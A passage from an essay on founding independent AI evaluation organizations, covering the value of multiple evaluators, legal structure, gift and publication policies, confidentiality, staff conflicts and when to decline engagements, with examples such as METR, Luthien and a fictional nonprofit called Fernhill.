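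If somebody assigns one of the three evaluators at random, the chance that it reports the fault is about 0.63. If all three examine the model and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one reports the fault is 1 − (0.1 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.98. The real figure would be lower, because evaluators with similar training and methods tend to miss the same things. A founder is therefore more likely to add a useful second opinion by hiring people with a different background from METR's and using different methods.

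An evaluator that the developer avoids can still help by testing public models. If it finds a fault that the developer's chosen evaluator missed, readers will trust that evaluator's next mild report less.

### What to settle before founding

Founders can try working together before they create a legal entity. Hobbhahn suggests that two to five people spend half a year on a project with independent funding, then disband if it doesn't go well. They may also find early help from Catalyze Impact, which incubates AI safety research organizations, according to a comment on *Why isn't there a Charity Entrepreneurship program for AI*.

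If the project goes well, its founders have to choose a legal form. A nonprofit is the simpler choice for an organization that publishes audits or investigations, because it has no shareholders who would profit from a friendlier relationship with developers. A company can raise money from investors, which may suit founders who want to sell a tool that customers can test for themselves. Changing the legal form later is possible but takes work. Apollo's new company, for example, had to buy the nonprofit's intellectual property. Luthien, another safety organization that became a public benefit corporation, avoided this because its founders assigned their intellectual property to the company when they incorporated.

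Luthien's charter also allows an outside body to elect a director to guard the company's mission. The founders have put off that appointment without setting a deadline. Meanwhile, they hold shares with seven times the normal voting rights. Those votes can protect the mission from changes by investors, but not by the founders. An evaluator that wants strangers to trust it should fill such a seat before its first assessment.

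The founders also need a gift policy, which will be easier to agree on before anyone offers them a large sum. They may need it before the organization has a name. When Brundage left OpenAI, the company offered his future organization money, free use of its models and early access to new ones, and promised not to review his publications in return. Brundage appreciated the offer but postponed the decision, because accepting might compromise his independence or make people doubt it. OpenAI wasn't among the donors he named when AVERI launched. The policy should have separate rules for cash, gifts from employees and free use of models.

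Publication terms can determine whether founding was worthwhile. In the worked example, the outsider had a 0.4 chance of seeing the evidence and a 0.8 chance of being believed. She would need more than a 0.45 chance of publishing her findings intact to do better than the insider. A contract that lets the developer veto her report could easily reduce that chance below 0.45. Founders could accept narrow redactions, refuse any veto over their conclusions, and insist on telling readers what they weren't allowed to examine.

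A new evaluator must also be able to protect any information it agrees to keep confidential. METR's confidentiality rules cover its funding, policy work and relationships with developers, as well as unreleased models (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026). A new organization needs similar rules before it asks for access.

Rules on staff conflicts should cover the founders first, especially if they have just left a developer. They could avoid work on that company for a year or two, but this is harder in a small organization. Two of the nine researchers at Fernhill, the imaginary nonprofit, used to work for a developer. If both have to avoid that company, Fernhill loses the only people who know the developer's systems from the inside. Fernhill could let them explain how the systems work but not judge the results. It could then describe this arrangement in its report.

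Finally, founders should write down when they would refuse an engagement. Fernhill might require ten working days with the version of a model the developer intends to release, and the right to publish its conclusions. If a developer offers less, Fernhill could decline, or do the work and call it a limited test. METR did the latter when it told people not to treat its early work as audits.

Another problem is that some engagements might help developers build more capable models. Epoch AI's *Support us* acknowledges that many of Epoch's projects may do this, and explains that Epoch chooses them to improve public understanding of where AI is going. An organization founded to make AI safer might reasonably refuse the same work, even if the developer let it publish everything. But it can afford to refuse only if it can pay its staff for several months without the fee.
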